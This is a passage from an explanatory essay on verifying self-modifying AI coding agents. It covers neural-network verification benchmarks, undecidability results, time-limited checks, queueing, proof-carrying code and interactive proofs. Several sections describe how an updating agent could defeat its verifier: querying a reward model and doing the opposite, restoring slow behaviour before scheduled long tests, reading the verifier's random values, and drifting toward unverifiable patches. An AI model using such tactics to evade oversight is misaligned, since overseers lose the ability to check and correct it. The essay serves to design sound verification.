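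Katz and colleagues tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its networks have 300 units each, which allows about 10<sup>90</sup> patterns. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 of them with a limit of 116 seconds per check, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds for many.

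α,β-CROWN first calculates rough limits on what each unit can output for the inputs in question. A unit that is always on or always off for those inputs needs no further attention. If the limits do not settle the matter, the tool splits the problem in two, for example by treating one undecided unit as on in one half and off in the other, and recalculates. The cost depends mainly on how many splits it needs, which can be far fewer than the number of units would allow.

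The competition's main track had 3,373 checks with an average time limit of 141 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows some of the test sets that Ladner and colleagues describe.

| Test set | Parameters per network | Checks | Average time limit | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds | 100% |
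| safeNLP (classifying sentences) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| VGGNet16 (classifying images) | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes | 100% |
| TinyImageNet (classifying images) | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 (classifying images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 8 minutes | 80% |

A network's size is a poor guide to how long it takes to verify. The tools did better on VGGNet16, the largest network, than on networks a fortieth of its size, partly because some of the VGGNet16 checks allow only one pixel to change. On traffic signs, all 36 verdicts were counterexamples, so no tool proved any property.

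The result most relevant to language models is also the least certain. One test set uses transformers, the type of network behind language models, but with only about 70,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN settled 61.5% of these checks, while a tool called ACT reported proving all 200. The designers had removed nearly all cases with counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "safe" would have scored the same. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other test sets. ACT may be a real advance, but this test set is not enough to confirm that.

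None of this comes close to certifying a coding agent. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) shows that the competition's largest network had not changed from the previous year. Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose agent became less likely to refuse harmful requests, has about 3,500 times as many parameters as that network. Most of the competition's properties are also far narrower than "never deletes a file outside the working directory". A typical one is that small changes to a given picture do not change its label.

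The 94% also doesn't estimate how often a check is easy, because the designers chose the cases and the time limits. The preparation of one test set gives a better estimate. Its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. The tool reached no verdict on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, or 5%. The share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks, even though the designer had trained all six to be provably robust. The unsettled checks alone used about 832 hours of computing, or nearly five weeks.

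For a sequence of updates, a 5% failure rate is high. If each update needs one such check and the outcomes are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 80 updates gets no verdict. A certificate may also require many checks. If the operator had wanted a verdict on all 10,000 images, none of the six networks would have qualified, since each had at least 132 unsettled checks. So even when most checks are quick, a self-updating system can run into the hard cases regularly.

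### Whether updates drift towards hard checks

These figures describe networks that people designed. A self-updating system might produce hard cases more often, because its updates are selected. If versions survive by passing checks, the survivors may increasingly be ones that the verifier cannot judge properly.

The strength of this effect depends on what the operator does with unsettled checks. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of an agent's patches are too hard to check in the time available, the operator accepts these, and half of all other patches fail. A hard patch is then twice as likely to survive as an ordinary one. If successors write the same kind of patch as their parents, the odds of a hard patch double every round, and its share rises from 5% to 63% after five rounds. If the operator rejects unsettled patches instead, no hard patch survives. Real agents would inherit the tendency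 less reliably than this example assumes. Still, the share of hard patches can grow without any agent intending to deceive the verifier.

Selecting for performance may have a similar effect. The six networks in the 60,000 checks form three pairs, each with a standard and a wider version. In one pair, the wider network was more accurate (85.4% against 83.5%), but α,β-CROWN failed to settle 14.3% of its checks, compared with 6.6% for the standard network. In another, the wider network raised accuracy from 41.2% to 41.9% and the unsettled share from 2.4% to 4.0%. In the third, accuracy rose slightly and the unsettled share stayed the same. A proposer that kept the more accurate network would therefore have made checking harder in two of the three pairs. Three pairs are not much evidence, but the pattern is plausible because extra units improve accuracy and also give the verifier more to split.

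A version can also become harder to check without behaving differently. Relusplitter, a program that supplied another of the competition's test sets, rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its units switch between on and off. α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 checks in that set, but most other tools did not. If a proposer happened to make such a rewrite, benchmark scores would not reveal it, because the network would perform just as well as before.

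Cases designed to be difficult can also cause wrong verdicts. SoundnessBench contains networks with hidden counterexamples that standard search methods tend to miss. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result in the main track came from this set, and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, had eight incorrect results there. Young similarly suggests that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, are worst-case inputs that adversaries have found. This fits the idea that a search can find a checker's weak spots, but a jailbreak may succeed because training never covered that kind of request, so its success is not evidence that the request was computationally hard to judge.

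Selection can also make checks easier. Some of the competition's networks come from training methods designed to reduce the computation needed for later verification, and an operator could similarly favour patches that the verifier can decide on quickly. This may reduce performance somewhat, and a verifier that cannot detect a certain kind of flaw would still approve patches that contain it.

For programs in general, no deadline is long enough to guarantee a sound and complete verdict on everything a proposer might write. This worst case does not determine whether the next 80 patches to a particular agent will be quick to check, which depends on the property, the proposer and how unsettled checks are handled. An operator can partly find out by recording how long each check takes. If the times rise from version to version while the code stays about the same size, the updates are probably drifting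 towards harder cases.

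## Setting a time limit on each check

An operator can ensure that every check ends by stopping it after a fixed time. But running a new version for eight hours shows only what it does in eight hours, so the verdict covers only that period. Moser and colleagues prove that, without limits, no verifier that compares each proposed version with the current one can always finish and always be right. Limits make correct verdicts possible, but only about behaviour within those limits. Moser and colleagues have also written their three main theorems in Lean, a language whose software checks each step of a proof.

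### A program that is good if rejected

Theorem 1 uses a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and returns 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Replacing program *p* with program *q* is an improvement if *q* has the higher score. The verifier *V* looks at both programs and must always finish with "accept" or "reject". According to the theorem, no *V* accepts every improvement and nothing else. Suppose there were one:

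1. Let *p* be a program that returns 0, so that its score is 0.
2. Write a program *q* that contains a copy of its own text.
3. On input 0, *q* runs *V* on the pair (*p*, *q*). If *V* accepts, *q* returns 0. If *V* rejects, *q* returns 1.
4. If *V* accepts *q*, then *q* scores 0 and *V* has accepted something no better than *p*. If *V* rejects *q*, then *q* scores 1 and *V* has rejected an improvement.

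Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. The result adds a method for building a program that defeats any given verifier, and the method works in other settings too. Their Theorem 2 covers a search that only has to return one improvement if the proposer's list contains any, and a list built around a program like *q* also defeats this search. Letting the verifier make random choices doesn't help, because if it were wrong at most a third of the time, a computer could work through every possible sequence of coin tosses and take the majority verdict, which would again give the impossible *V*. Keeping the verifier secret makes *q* harder to write, but *q* still exists.

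A real proposer is unlikely to write *q*, but it can do something similar if it can predict the verdict. Moser and colleagues suggest it might learn to predict it by asking the reviewer directly, observing which past patches passed, or reading the reviewer's comments.

The proof requires *V* to always finish. If *V* ran forever on *q*, then *q*, which has to wait for *V*, would never return anything and would score 0, but *V* would not have given a wrong verdict. A time limit that forces a verdict rules out this case, so some verdicts about what programs eventually do will be wrong. To get correct verdicts, the operator also has to change the question *V* answers.

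### What the limits restore

Theorem 3 asks whether a program returns 1 within *T* steps. It also sets a maximum number of proposals, *B*, and a maximum number of steps for generating each one, *T*<sub>E</sub>. The search for an improvement then works as follows:

1. Run the current program for at most *T* steps and record its score.
2. Generate a proposal, and skip it if this takes more than *T*<sub>E</sub> steps.
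3. Run the proposal for at most *T* steps, and return it if it scores higher than the current program.
4. Otherwise move on to the next proposal. After *B* proposals, report that there is no improvement.

Scoring the current program takes at most *T* steps, and each proposal takes at most *T*<sub>E</sub> + *T*. For *B* proposals, the total is at most (*B* + 1)*T* + *B*·*T*<sub>E</sub> steps, not counting the computer's own bookkeeping. If *T* is one hour, *T*<sub>E</sub> is half an hour and there are ten proposals, the search takes at most 11 + 5 = 16 hours. Because the proposals don't depend on each other, an operator with enough machines could finish in an hour and a half.

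A score of 0 or 1 can improve only once, so a longer sequence of updates needs more tasks. With ten tasks at an hour each, the running time is ten times as long, and the total is 110 + 5 = 115 hours on one machine, or nearly five days.

Within these limits, any proposal the search returns is better than the current program, and the search always returns one if the proposer generated an improvement in time. The limits can vary, for example by giving longer programs more time, as long as the verifier can calculate them before the search starts.

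The program *q* no longer works against this search. Moser and colleagues explain that *q* would have to run the whole search inside itself, which takes longer than *T*. Suppose *q* did finish within *T* steps. Then the search would run *q* to completion, so the search would take at least as many steps as *q*. But *q* runs the search before it answers, so *q* would take more steps than the search. These contradict each other, so *q* must exceed the limit. It therefore scores 0, and the search correctly passes over it.

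This protection works only if the check takes at least as long as the behaviour it checks. Suppose an agent has an hour for each task, and the verifier is a reward model (a model trained to score other models' work) that answers in two seconds. A version of the agent that can run the reward model can get its verdict, do the opposite, and still finish well within the hour. The reward model is then wrong about at least one program, even when the question covers only the first hour. The operator can block the agent's access to the reward model, but the protection then depends on keeping the reward model secret.

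### What happens beyond the limit

The example of a self-updating system that got worse while its test score rose comes from Moser and colleagues' Proposition 2. The table shows a smaller version with ten tasks and five updates, in which the slow solutions wait until the time limit has passed and then give the right answer.

| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Wrong | Score without a time limit |
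|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The time-limited score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5. A verifier that is sound and complete for the time-limited score accepts all five updates. Time limits therefore prevent the contradiction in Theorem 1 but not this kind of decline.

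The decline matters only if the agent runs longer in use than in the tests. If the operator always stops it at the tests' time limit, users never receive the slow answers, so the change from 0 to 5 is an improvement for them. If the tests stop after an hour but users leave the agent running overnight, they lose half of what it could do. The mismatch is more dangerous when the check is for something the agent must never do. A version that starts deleting files after 61 minutes would pass a one-hour check.

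Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the usual limit for each update and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. In the ten-task example, if the operator runs the longer test after every second update, the system loses at most two tasks before someone notices. The operator can then go back to the last version that passed the longer test, but this discards the updates made since.

They leave open how fast the true score can fall when the proposer adapts to the re-evaluation schedule. A proposer that knew the dates could restore the slow solutions just before each long test. Random timing would make this harder. If each update has a 20% chance of getting the long test, the chance that ten updates in a row avoid it is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. If the long test takes ten times as long as the usual one, testing at this rate roughly triples the average checking time. The long test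 would still miss behaviour that starts only after its time limit.

### How a limit shortens the queue

A long check also delays every proposal waiting behind it. Suppose that many agents independently send proposals to one verifier, which checks them in order of arrival. Proposals arrive at random, on average one every 10 hours. The verifier finishes 99% of checks in 4 hours, but the other 1% take 400 hours. These invented figures illustrate how much a few long checks can matter.

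Let λ be the number of proposals per hour and *S* the length of a check. E[*S*] is the average of *S*, and E[*S*²] is the average of its square. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result about queues from the early 1930s, gives the average wait before a check begins:

*W* = λE[*S*²] / (2(1 − λE[*S*]))

Here λ is 0.1. The average check takes 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 400 = 7.96 hours, so the verifier is busy about 80% of the time. But E[*S*²] is 0.99 × 16 + 0.01 × 160,000 = 1,615.84, so the average wait for a check that usually takes 4 hours is 161.584 / 0.408, or about 396 hours (more than 16 days).

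The rare long checks cause nearly all of this delay. If every check took exactly 7.96 hours, the verifier would be just as busy, but the average wait would be under 16 hours. While a 400-hour check is running, about 40 new proposals arrive.

If the operator stops every check at 8 hours, E[*S*] falls to 4.04 and E[*S*²] to 16.48. The average wait is then 1.648 / 1.192, or about 1.4 hours, but one proposal in a hundred gets no verdict.

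The limit also keeps the queue from growing forever. The formula works only if λE[*S*] is below 1, meaning the verifier can finish checks faster than proposals arrive. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) uses the same condition for a server that runs a language model. Without a limit, the verifier in the example falls permanently behind once about 1.5% of checks take 400 hours. If a proposer's updates became harder to check over time, that share could easily rise from 1% to 2%. With an 8-hour limit, the verifier would keep up even if every check ran out of time.

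*A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length* (2024) analyses a similar limit on the length of a language model's answers. A lower limit shortens the wait but cuts off the longer answers that some users need. Part of an answer may still be useful to them, but an unfinished safety check is worth less because the dangerous case may be in the part that the verifier didn't reach.

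This calculation applies to many independent proposals, not to a strict chain. In a chain, the next version doesn't exist until the verifier has approved the current one, so no queue forms. If writing a patch takes 10 hours, the limit only reduces the average cycle from about 18 hours to 14. The limit mainly helps a chain by preventing very long interruptions. Over 80 updates, there is about a 55% chance of at least one 400-hour check, which would stop the chain for nearly 17 days. With the limit, the chain loses 8 hours and the proposer can try a different patch.

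### What to do when time runs out

A timeout is not evidence that a version is unsafe, so the operator needs a rule for versions without a verdict.

When a check runs out of time, the safest rule is to refuse the update and keep the old version. A sound verifier stays sound under this rule, because a refusal never lets a bad update through. However, some good updates will never go into use. If hard-to-check updates are also the most useful ones, refusing 1% of proposals could lose much more than 1% of the progress. The operator can tell the proposer that time ran out and ask for a smaller patch, although this also gives the proposer information about the verifier.

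Gumbau Mezquita argues that a verifier gives no ground for trust if it rejects a system whose observed behaviour is entirely correct. His argument concerns verifiers that only observe a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. They cannot guarantee good behaviour on infinitely many other inputs because they observe too little. Rejecting more versions does not make their approvals less reliable. A verifier that reads the code can reject many safe versions because time ran out and still be right whenever it approves one.

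The operator could instead approve the version provisionally and continue the check while the version runs. This brings back the uncertified window for the versions that are hardest to verify. It also favours patches that are slow to verify, which can then spread through later versions. A patch could be slow to verify by accident, for example because it adds a long loop before the part that matters. Provisional approval makes most sense when the old version has a known fault, such as leaking passwords, and the new one appears to fix it. Even then, the operator should restrict what the new version can access, prevent it from writing further versions until the check is complete, and set an expiry date for the approval.

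Escalation sends the version to a longer check or a person. In the queueing example, suppose a second verifier takes over each check that reaches 8 hours and continues where the first stopped. It receives about one case every 1,000 hours, and each case needs another 392 hours of checking. If these cases also arrive at random, the same formula gives an average wait of about 126 hours for the second verifier. A hard proposal then gets its verdict after about 528 hours on average, compared with 796 when all proposals share one queue with no limit. Easy proposals still wait only 1.4 hours. Escalation therefore helps even the proposals that take longest, though the operator has to pay for another verifier.

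Zhang and colleagues already test their coding agent in stages, but they do so to give the most testing to the versions that look best. A version gets the last 140 tasks only if it solves more than 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive. A safety check should also give more time to versions that remain in doubt, including ones with mediocre scores, if the operator intends to use them.

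A person can also examine the unsettled cases. Moser and colleagues point out that their theorems cover only fully automated verifiers, so they don't limit one that consults a human. But this gives no reason to expect the human to be right. Human reviewers also have limited time. If proposals arrive every 10 hours and 1% are unsettled, a reviewer gets one about every six weeks. If they arrive every hour and 5% are unsettled, the reviewer gets more than one a day. Escalation therefore needs a final deadline too, and refusing any proposal still unsettled by then is the only choice that keeps the whole procedure sound.

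### Restricting AI to programs that stop

A time limit on checking does not restrict what a version does after the check. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose limiting the AI system itself. They assume a judge function that takes an input and the system's output and returns true if the output is acceptable. No algorithm can decide for every program whether all its outputs would pass. They argue that the question becomes decidable if developers build only systems that always halt, meaning they reach a final state after finitely many steps.

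The simplest case Melo and colleagues consider is a neural network with a fixed amount of computation and an input of *L* bits. An operator could run it on all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs and apply the judge to each output. An agent is harder to check because it runs a language model repeatedly in a loop that might never end. They suggest either a counter that stops the whole loop after a set number of steps or a built-in parameter that eventually makes the model produce only a final output.

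Safety can be undecidable even for systems that always halt. For any program M, we can build a system that takes a number *n*, runs M for *n* steps, and returns something harmful if M has stopped by then and something harmless otherwise. This system answers every input in finite time, but it is safe on all inputs only if M never stops, so a general method for deciding whether such systems are safe would solve the halting problem. The question becomes decidable if one maximum number of steps applies to all inputs, because the system can then read only a limited part of any input, which leaves finitely many cases to check. The counter that Melo and colleagues propose sets such a maximum, so their main design works even though the general claim is too strong.

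They also suggest a softer method, in which the system's reward falls the longer it runs, until continuing always loses more reward than it could gain. They present this as a mathematical guarantee of halting. Unlike a counter outside the system, which stops it whatever it chooses, this guarantee holds only if the system chooses what maximises that reward, and training may not produce a system that does.

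A decidable check can still take too long to run, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A prompt of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each has about 10<sup>2408</sup> possible values. They suggest designing for something like 2<sup>80</sup> possibilities instead of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. Even 2<sup>80</sup> steps would take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second, or two weeks on a supercomputer a billion times faster. Two weeks might be acceptable for a single release, but hardly for a system that updates itself several times a day.

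Gumbau Mezquita raises two objections to Melo and colleagues, one from each part of his Theorem 6. The first is that checking even one finite system can take an enormous amount of computation. He is right, and Melo and colleagues largely concede the point. The second is that no algorithm can decide safety across all finite configurations. This applies only if later versions can grow without limit, which the operator can prevent by keeping the same caps on memory and running time through every update.

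The caps only work if updates can't remove them. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the agent can't edit the code that maintains the archive and selects which agent to modify. An operator could protect a step counter in the same way. The counter also has to cover everything the agent does. If it restarts with each task, an agent that saves notes between tasks can continue the same work indefinitely.

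Melo and colleagues also describe a less demanding option, in which the operator runs the judge on each output as the system produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a standard answer that the judge is known to accept. This works for any system that always halts, whatever its code, so a new version could start running at once as long as updates cannot change the judge. The operator would no longer need to certify each version for this property, but would have to run the judge on every output.

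For an agent, the judge would need to see several outputs together, because a series of commands can do damage even if each is acceptable alone. Each check would also have to finish before the command runs. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge, and a time limit does not make that easier.

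## Making the proposer supply the proof

A verifier often runs out of time searching for evidence that a version is safe. The proposer can do that search instead and submit the evidence with the update. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so the verifier can check it by going down the list. Finding a proof is much harder, because a program that tries all possible proofs in order of size takes time exponential in the size of the shortest one that works. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 10<sup>50</sup> texts of 50 symbols, though a computer can check any one of them almost instantly.

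The operator still has to wait for somebody to find the proof, so moving the search to the proposer doesn't necessarily make updates faster. It can save time if the proposer wrote the patch in a particular way to keep it safe, because the proposer may then already have most of the argument.

### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine is a proposer and a verifier in one program. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes how it would rewrite itself:

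1. **Axioms.** The initial program contains formal statements about what each hardware instruction does, what computation costs, what is known about the environment, and what the program's own code is. Another axiom defines the utility function, usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
2. **Proof search.** One part of the program gets on with its ordinary task. Another part runs many small programs, called proof techniques, that build proofs. They can extend a proof only by quoting an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what is currently in the machine's memory. Because no incorrect line can enter a proof, the finished proof needs no separate check.
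3. **Target theorem.** A proof technique can also write a candidate replacement for the current program. The search is for a theorem that switching to this candidate at a stated time *t* gives higher expected utility than carrying on with the current program.
4. **Switch.** When a proof technique reaches such a theorem, the machine checks that it can still act before time *t*. If so, it sets a switch bit, waits until *t* has passed and hands control to the candidate, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof search.

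The current program might find a better candidate later if it kept running, so the theorem also shows that switching now is better than waiting. A safety check doesn't need to show this much. Schmidhuber offers a weaker version, requiring only that the switch make things no worse.

The time *t* is a deadline for the proof. If the proof arrives after *t*, the switch it describes can no longer happen, so the machine ignores the proof and needs a theorem about a later time.

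The old program keeps running until the machine has proved that a replacement is worthwhile. The proof concerns expected utility, so if the utility function puts no value on a user's files, the machine may correctly prove that it should delete them. It may also prove that it should remove the proof search to free computing time, and then later changes would need no proof. Schmidhuber answers that the theorem already accounts for later changes, because the expected utility of a switch includes everything that follows from it. That is right if the axioms are true, but an error in the axioms about the environment could then affect every later version.

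The wait for a proof may also be very long. The initial search gives each proof technique a share of the running time that depends on the technique's length. Schmidhuber proves that if some technique finds a proof in *f* steps, the whole search takes at most a constant multiple of *f*, where the constant is roughly the number of possible techniques of the same length as that technique. Suppose the programming language has 20 instructions, and the right technique is ten instructions long and takes 1,000 steps. The search could need about 10<sup>16</sup> steps, or four months at a billion steps per second. If the technique is fifteen instructions long, the search could need about a million years.

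There may also be no proof to find. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove within its time and memory, but argues that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". The Darwin Gödel Machine is evidence against this, because Zhang and colleagues more than doubled the agent's score by testing patches, with no proof that any of them was an improvement. Tests don't provide the same guarantee as proofs, but an operator who accepts only proofs would have rejected all of those updates.

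### Proof-carrying code

Researchers have built a working version of this division of labour for much smaller programs. An operating system's kernel, the part with full access to the machine, sometimes has to run code that a user supplies. One example is a packet filter, which decides which network packets the user's program receives. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had the user supply a safety proof along with the filter:

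1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy. A filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area, may write only to the scratch area, and may jump only forwards in its own code.
2. The user writes the filter, and a fixed procedure turns its code into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the filter obeys the policy.
3. The user's software finds a proof of the formula and attaches it to the filter.
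4. The kernel works out the formula again from the code it has received and checks that the attached proof is a proof of that formula.

The kernel recomputes the formula so that nobody can attach a proof about a different program. If someone alters the code after the proof is written, the formula usually changes and the proof no longer matches. If the proof still matches, the altered code also obeys the policy.

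On a 175-megahertz processor, Necula and Lee's software took about 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help, while the kernel's checker took between 0.78 and 2.35 milliseconds, making checking at least 2,000 times faster. The usual alternative was an interpreter that checked each operation while the filter ran, which made filters about ten times slower. For one filter, the time saved by avoiding the interpreter exceeded the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets, or a little over a second of traffic on a busy network. The checker was only about five pages of code, which matters because the operator has to trust it.

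The four filters had between 8 and 47 instructions and no loops. For a loop, the producer also has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass through the loop. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula works through a function that adds up a list of numbers. Its invariant is that one register holds a valid list and another holds an integer, which is enough to show that the function reads only the memory it should. A coding agent has many loops, including the main one, in which it calls a language model and runs the resulting commands. An invariant that rules out harmful commands in that loop is much harder to find.

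Necula points out that the producer has to prove a program safe only once, however often other people run it. A self-updating agent benefits less from this. If it patches itself every hour, it may need 24 new proofs a day, each useful for only an hour.

### Limiting the length of a proof

An operator can cap checking time in advance by rejecting proofs above a certain length, if each step takes a limited time to check. Some proof assistants allow a single step to require a long computation, so the operator must limit their running time too. Necula and Lee's checker took about 50 to 100 microseconds per instruction in a filter. At 50 microseconds per instruction, checking a program with a million instructions would take 50 seconds, but it could take longer because proofs for larger programs may grow faster than the code.

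The drawback is that the operator refuses every safe update whose shortest proof is over the limit. Raising the limit reduces refusals but can't eliminate them, because no computable limit is long enough for every provably safe program.

The operator can avoid the problem by accepting only kinds of programs that always have short proofs. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives the example of circuits built entirely from XOR gates, which output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1. The output of such a circuit depends only on which inputs it uses an odd number of times. The operator can therefore check whether two circuits with 100 inputs always agree by comparing two lists of 100 bits, instead of testing about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations of inputs. Real agents need more than XOR gates, but the same approach could work for parts of an agent, such as the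 code that decides which folders it may write to.

### What a proof-based verifier misses

A verifier that approves an update only when it comes with a valid proof always finishes, and it is sound if the proof system never proves anything false. Moser and colleagues score a program 1 if it stops and returns 1, and 0 otherwise. They argue that, under this score, such a verifier must miss infinitely many real improvements.

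A computer could list every update the verifier would approve by working through all possible proofs. But no computer can list every real improvement, because that would mean recognising every current program that scores 0, including those that score 0 because they never stop. The verifier must therefore miss infinitely many improvements, because if it missed only finitely many, adding them to the list of approved updates would make that list complete.

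The difficulty comes entirely from judging the current program. Suppose the current program stops and returns 0, which is easy to prove. Any better program stops and returns 1, and the record of its run proves this. Every improvement on this program therefore has a finite proof, so the verifier can approve all of them. This result doesn't affect an operator who can already show that the current version fails.

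The limit is harder to avoid for safety. If a program ever deletes a file outside its directory, the record of the run proves it. But a program that never does so may run forever, in which case no finite record shows that it is safe. So a sound proof-based verifier misses infinitely many safe programs, even if the operator knows everything about the current version.

It may not matter much that the verifier misses these safe programs, because it can approve a near-copy of each one. If a program never deletes a file outside its directory, we can add a guard that checks each deletion and stops the program if the file is outside. The guard never stops this program, so the program does what it did before, only a little more slowly. A short proof that every deletion goes through the guard is then enough to show that the new version is safe.

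Necula and Lee mention adding checks to make a proof easier, and they measured how much such checks slow a program. Their filters ran about 25% faster than versions with a check on each memory operation. But such checks only work for rules that a program can break in a single, recognisable action, so they would not help prove that an agent always finishes its task or never misleads a user.

### A compiler that compiles itself

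A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a processor runs. For decades, developers have often written a compiler in the language it translates and then used it to compile its next version. For a few compilers, researchers have proved that the machine code always does what the source code specifies. One of these, CakeML, can compile itself. The better-known CompCert can't, because it translates C but is mostly written in the language of the proof assistant Rocq.

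One proof can cover any number of rounds of self-compilation. If the original compiler is correct and compiles its own source code, the result does what that source code prescribes, so it is also a correct compiler. By induction, every later version is correct too if each version compiles the same source code to produce the next, so the operator doesn't need to check the later versions.

On its own, this loop soon stops producing anything new. If the compiler always translates the same source code in the same way, then after one round the new compiler produces an exact copy of itself. To improve further, the compiler could search through many correct translations for a faster one. This needs no new proof if the original proof covers whichever translation the search picks. Alternatively, somebody can change the source code, but then the proof has to change too.

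Repairing a proof can take far longer than checking it. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, reported in 2009 that one change to less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to re-verify. The change broke assumptions used in many other parts of the proof. Automated tools may have greatly reduced this work since then, but a small patch can still require a large repair. The operator therefore can't estimate the delay from the length of the patch.

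A proof also covers only the property that somebody specified. Suppose a company runs a verified compiler as a shared service. When a program has two correct translations, the compiler could choose between them based on another customer's confidential code. Every translation would be correct, but anyone who knew the rule could infer part of that code from the output.

The proof also has to be about the program that will run. Ken Thompson described in 1984 how a compiler could recognise its own source code and add a backdoor to the next compiled version, leaving no trace in the source. A proof about the source code alone would miss the backdoor.

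### Interactive proofs

The proofs so far are fixed texts. A verifier that can ask randomly chosen questions can check claims for which nobody knows a short written proof. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that has only polynomial time. An honest prover always succeeds if the claim is true, and any prover has only a small chance of succeeding if it is false. In 1990, Adi Shamir built on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan to show that the claims a verifier can check in this way are exactly those in PSPACE. Computer scientists write this as IP = PSPACE.

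The main tool is the sum-check protocol. Suppose the prover claims that *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> adds up to 6 over all eight ways of setting the three variables to 0 or 1. The verifier could easily add up eight cases itself, but with the protocol it doesn't need to. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101.

In the first round, the prover adds up the cases for *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> but leaves *x*<sub>1</sub> as a variable *X*, which gives the formula 2*X* + 2. The verifier checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed 6. It then picks a random number, here 5, and substitutes it for *X*. The result, 12, is the new claim, and the next round handles *x*<sub>2</sub> in the same way, with *x*<sub>1</sub> fixed at 5.

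| Round | Prover's formula | Verifier's check | Random value | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2*X* + 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 5 | 12 |
| 2 | 10*X* + 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 3 | 31 |
| 3 | *X* + 15 | 15 + 16 = 31 | 7 | 22 |

After three rounds, every variable has a value, and the verifier works out the original expression once: 5 × 3 + 7 = 22. This matches the last claim, so the verifier accepts.

Now suppose the prover falsely claims that the sum is 7. The formula 2*X* + 2 would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 3*X* + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 5. With the random value 5, this formula gives 17, but the true figure is 12, so the prover has another false claim to defend. It can send 15*X* + 1 in the second round, which leads to a claim of 46, and 16*X* + 15 in the third, which leads to 127, or 26 modulo 101. The verifier calculates 22 instead of 26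 and rejects the claim.

A false formula leaves the prover with a true claim to defend only if it agrees with the true formula at the random value. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one of the 101 possible values, so a false claim survives all three rounds with probability at most 3/101, or about 3%. With a prime near 10<sup>18</sup> instead of 101, the probability would be negligible.

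The prover must not be able to predict the random values. If it knew the first would be 5, it could send 58*X* + 25. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 108, which is 7 modulo 101, and its value at 5 is 315, which is 12 modulo 101. From then on the prover would be defending a true claim, and the verifier would accept the false sum. A self-updating agent that could read or influence the verifier's random numbers could do the same.

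For 100 variables, the verifier needs 100 short rounds and one evaluation of the expression, while adding up every case would take about 10<sup>30</sup> steps. To apply the method to safety, one writes a claim such as "no sequence of steps leads to a forbidden state" as a logical formula and then turns it into arithmetic, for example by replacing "and" with multiplication. Shamir's protocol has extra rounds that keep the resulting expressions from growing too complicated.

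This weakens Gumbau Mezquita's argument from PSPACE-hardness, because a fast verifier with a powerful prover can check any claim in PSPACE with only a tiny probability of error. The hardness of checking an agent in one finite environment therefore doesn't show that the verifier itself must be slow. This doesn't affect the second half of his theorem, because safety in all finite environments is undecidable and so outside PSPACE.

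The prover still has to do the hard computation, and in the general case every known method for it takes exponential time. An operator who waits for approval has to wait for the prover as well as the verifier, so a check that takes a second is little help if the prover needs a century. The main gain is that the operator doesn't have to trust the computer that produces the proof, so the proposer, or a company the operator knows nothing about, can run it.

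For some tasks, the prover has little or no extra work to do. Lu describes a standard randomised check for multiplying square matrices (tables of numbers), in which the prover only does the multiplication that somebody needed anyway. To test whether *A* times *B* equals *C*, the verifier picks a random column *v* of zeros and ones, works out *A*(*Bv*) and *Cv*, and compares them. In arithmetic modulo 2, a wrong *C* passes one test with a probability of at most one half, and two independent tests with a probability of at most one quarter. For matrices with 1,000 rows, the ordinary method of computing the product takes about a billion multiplications, while two tests take about six million.

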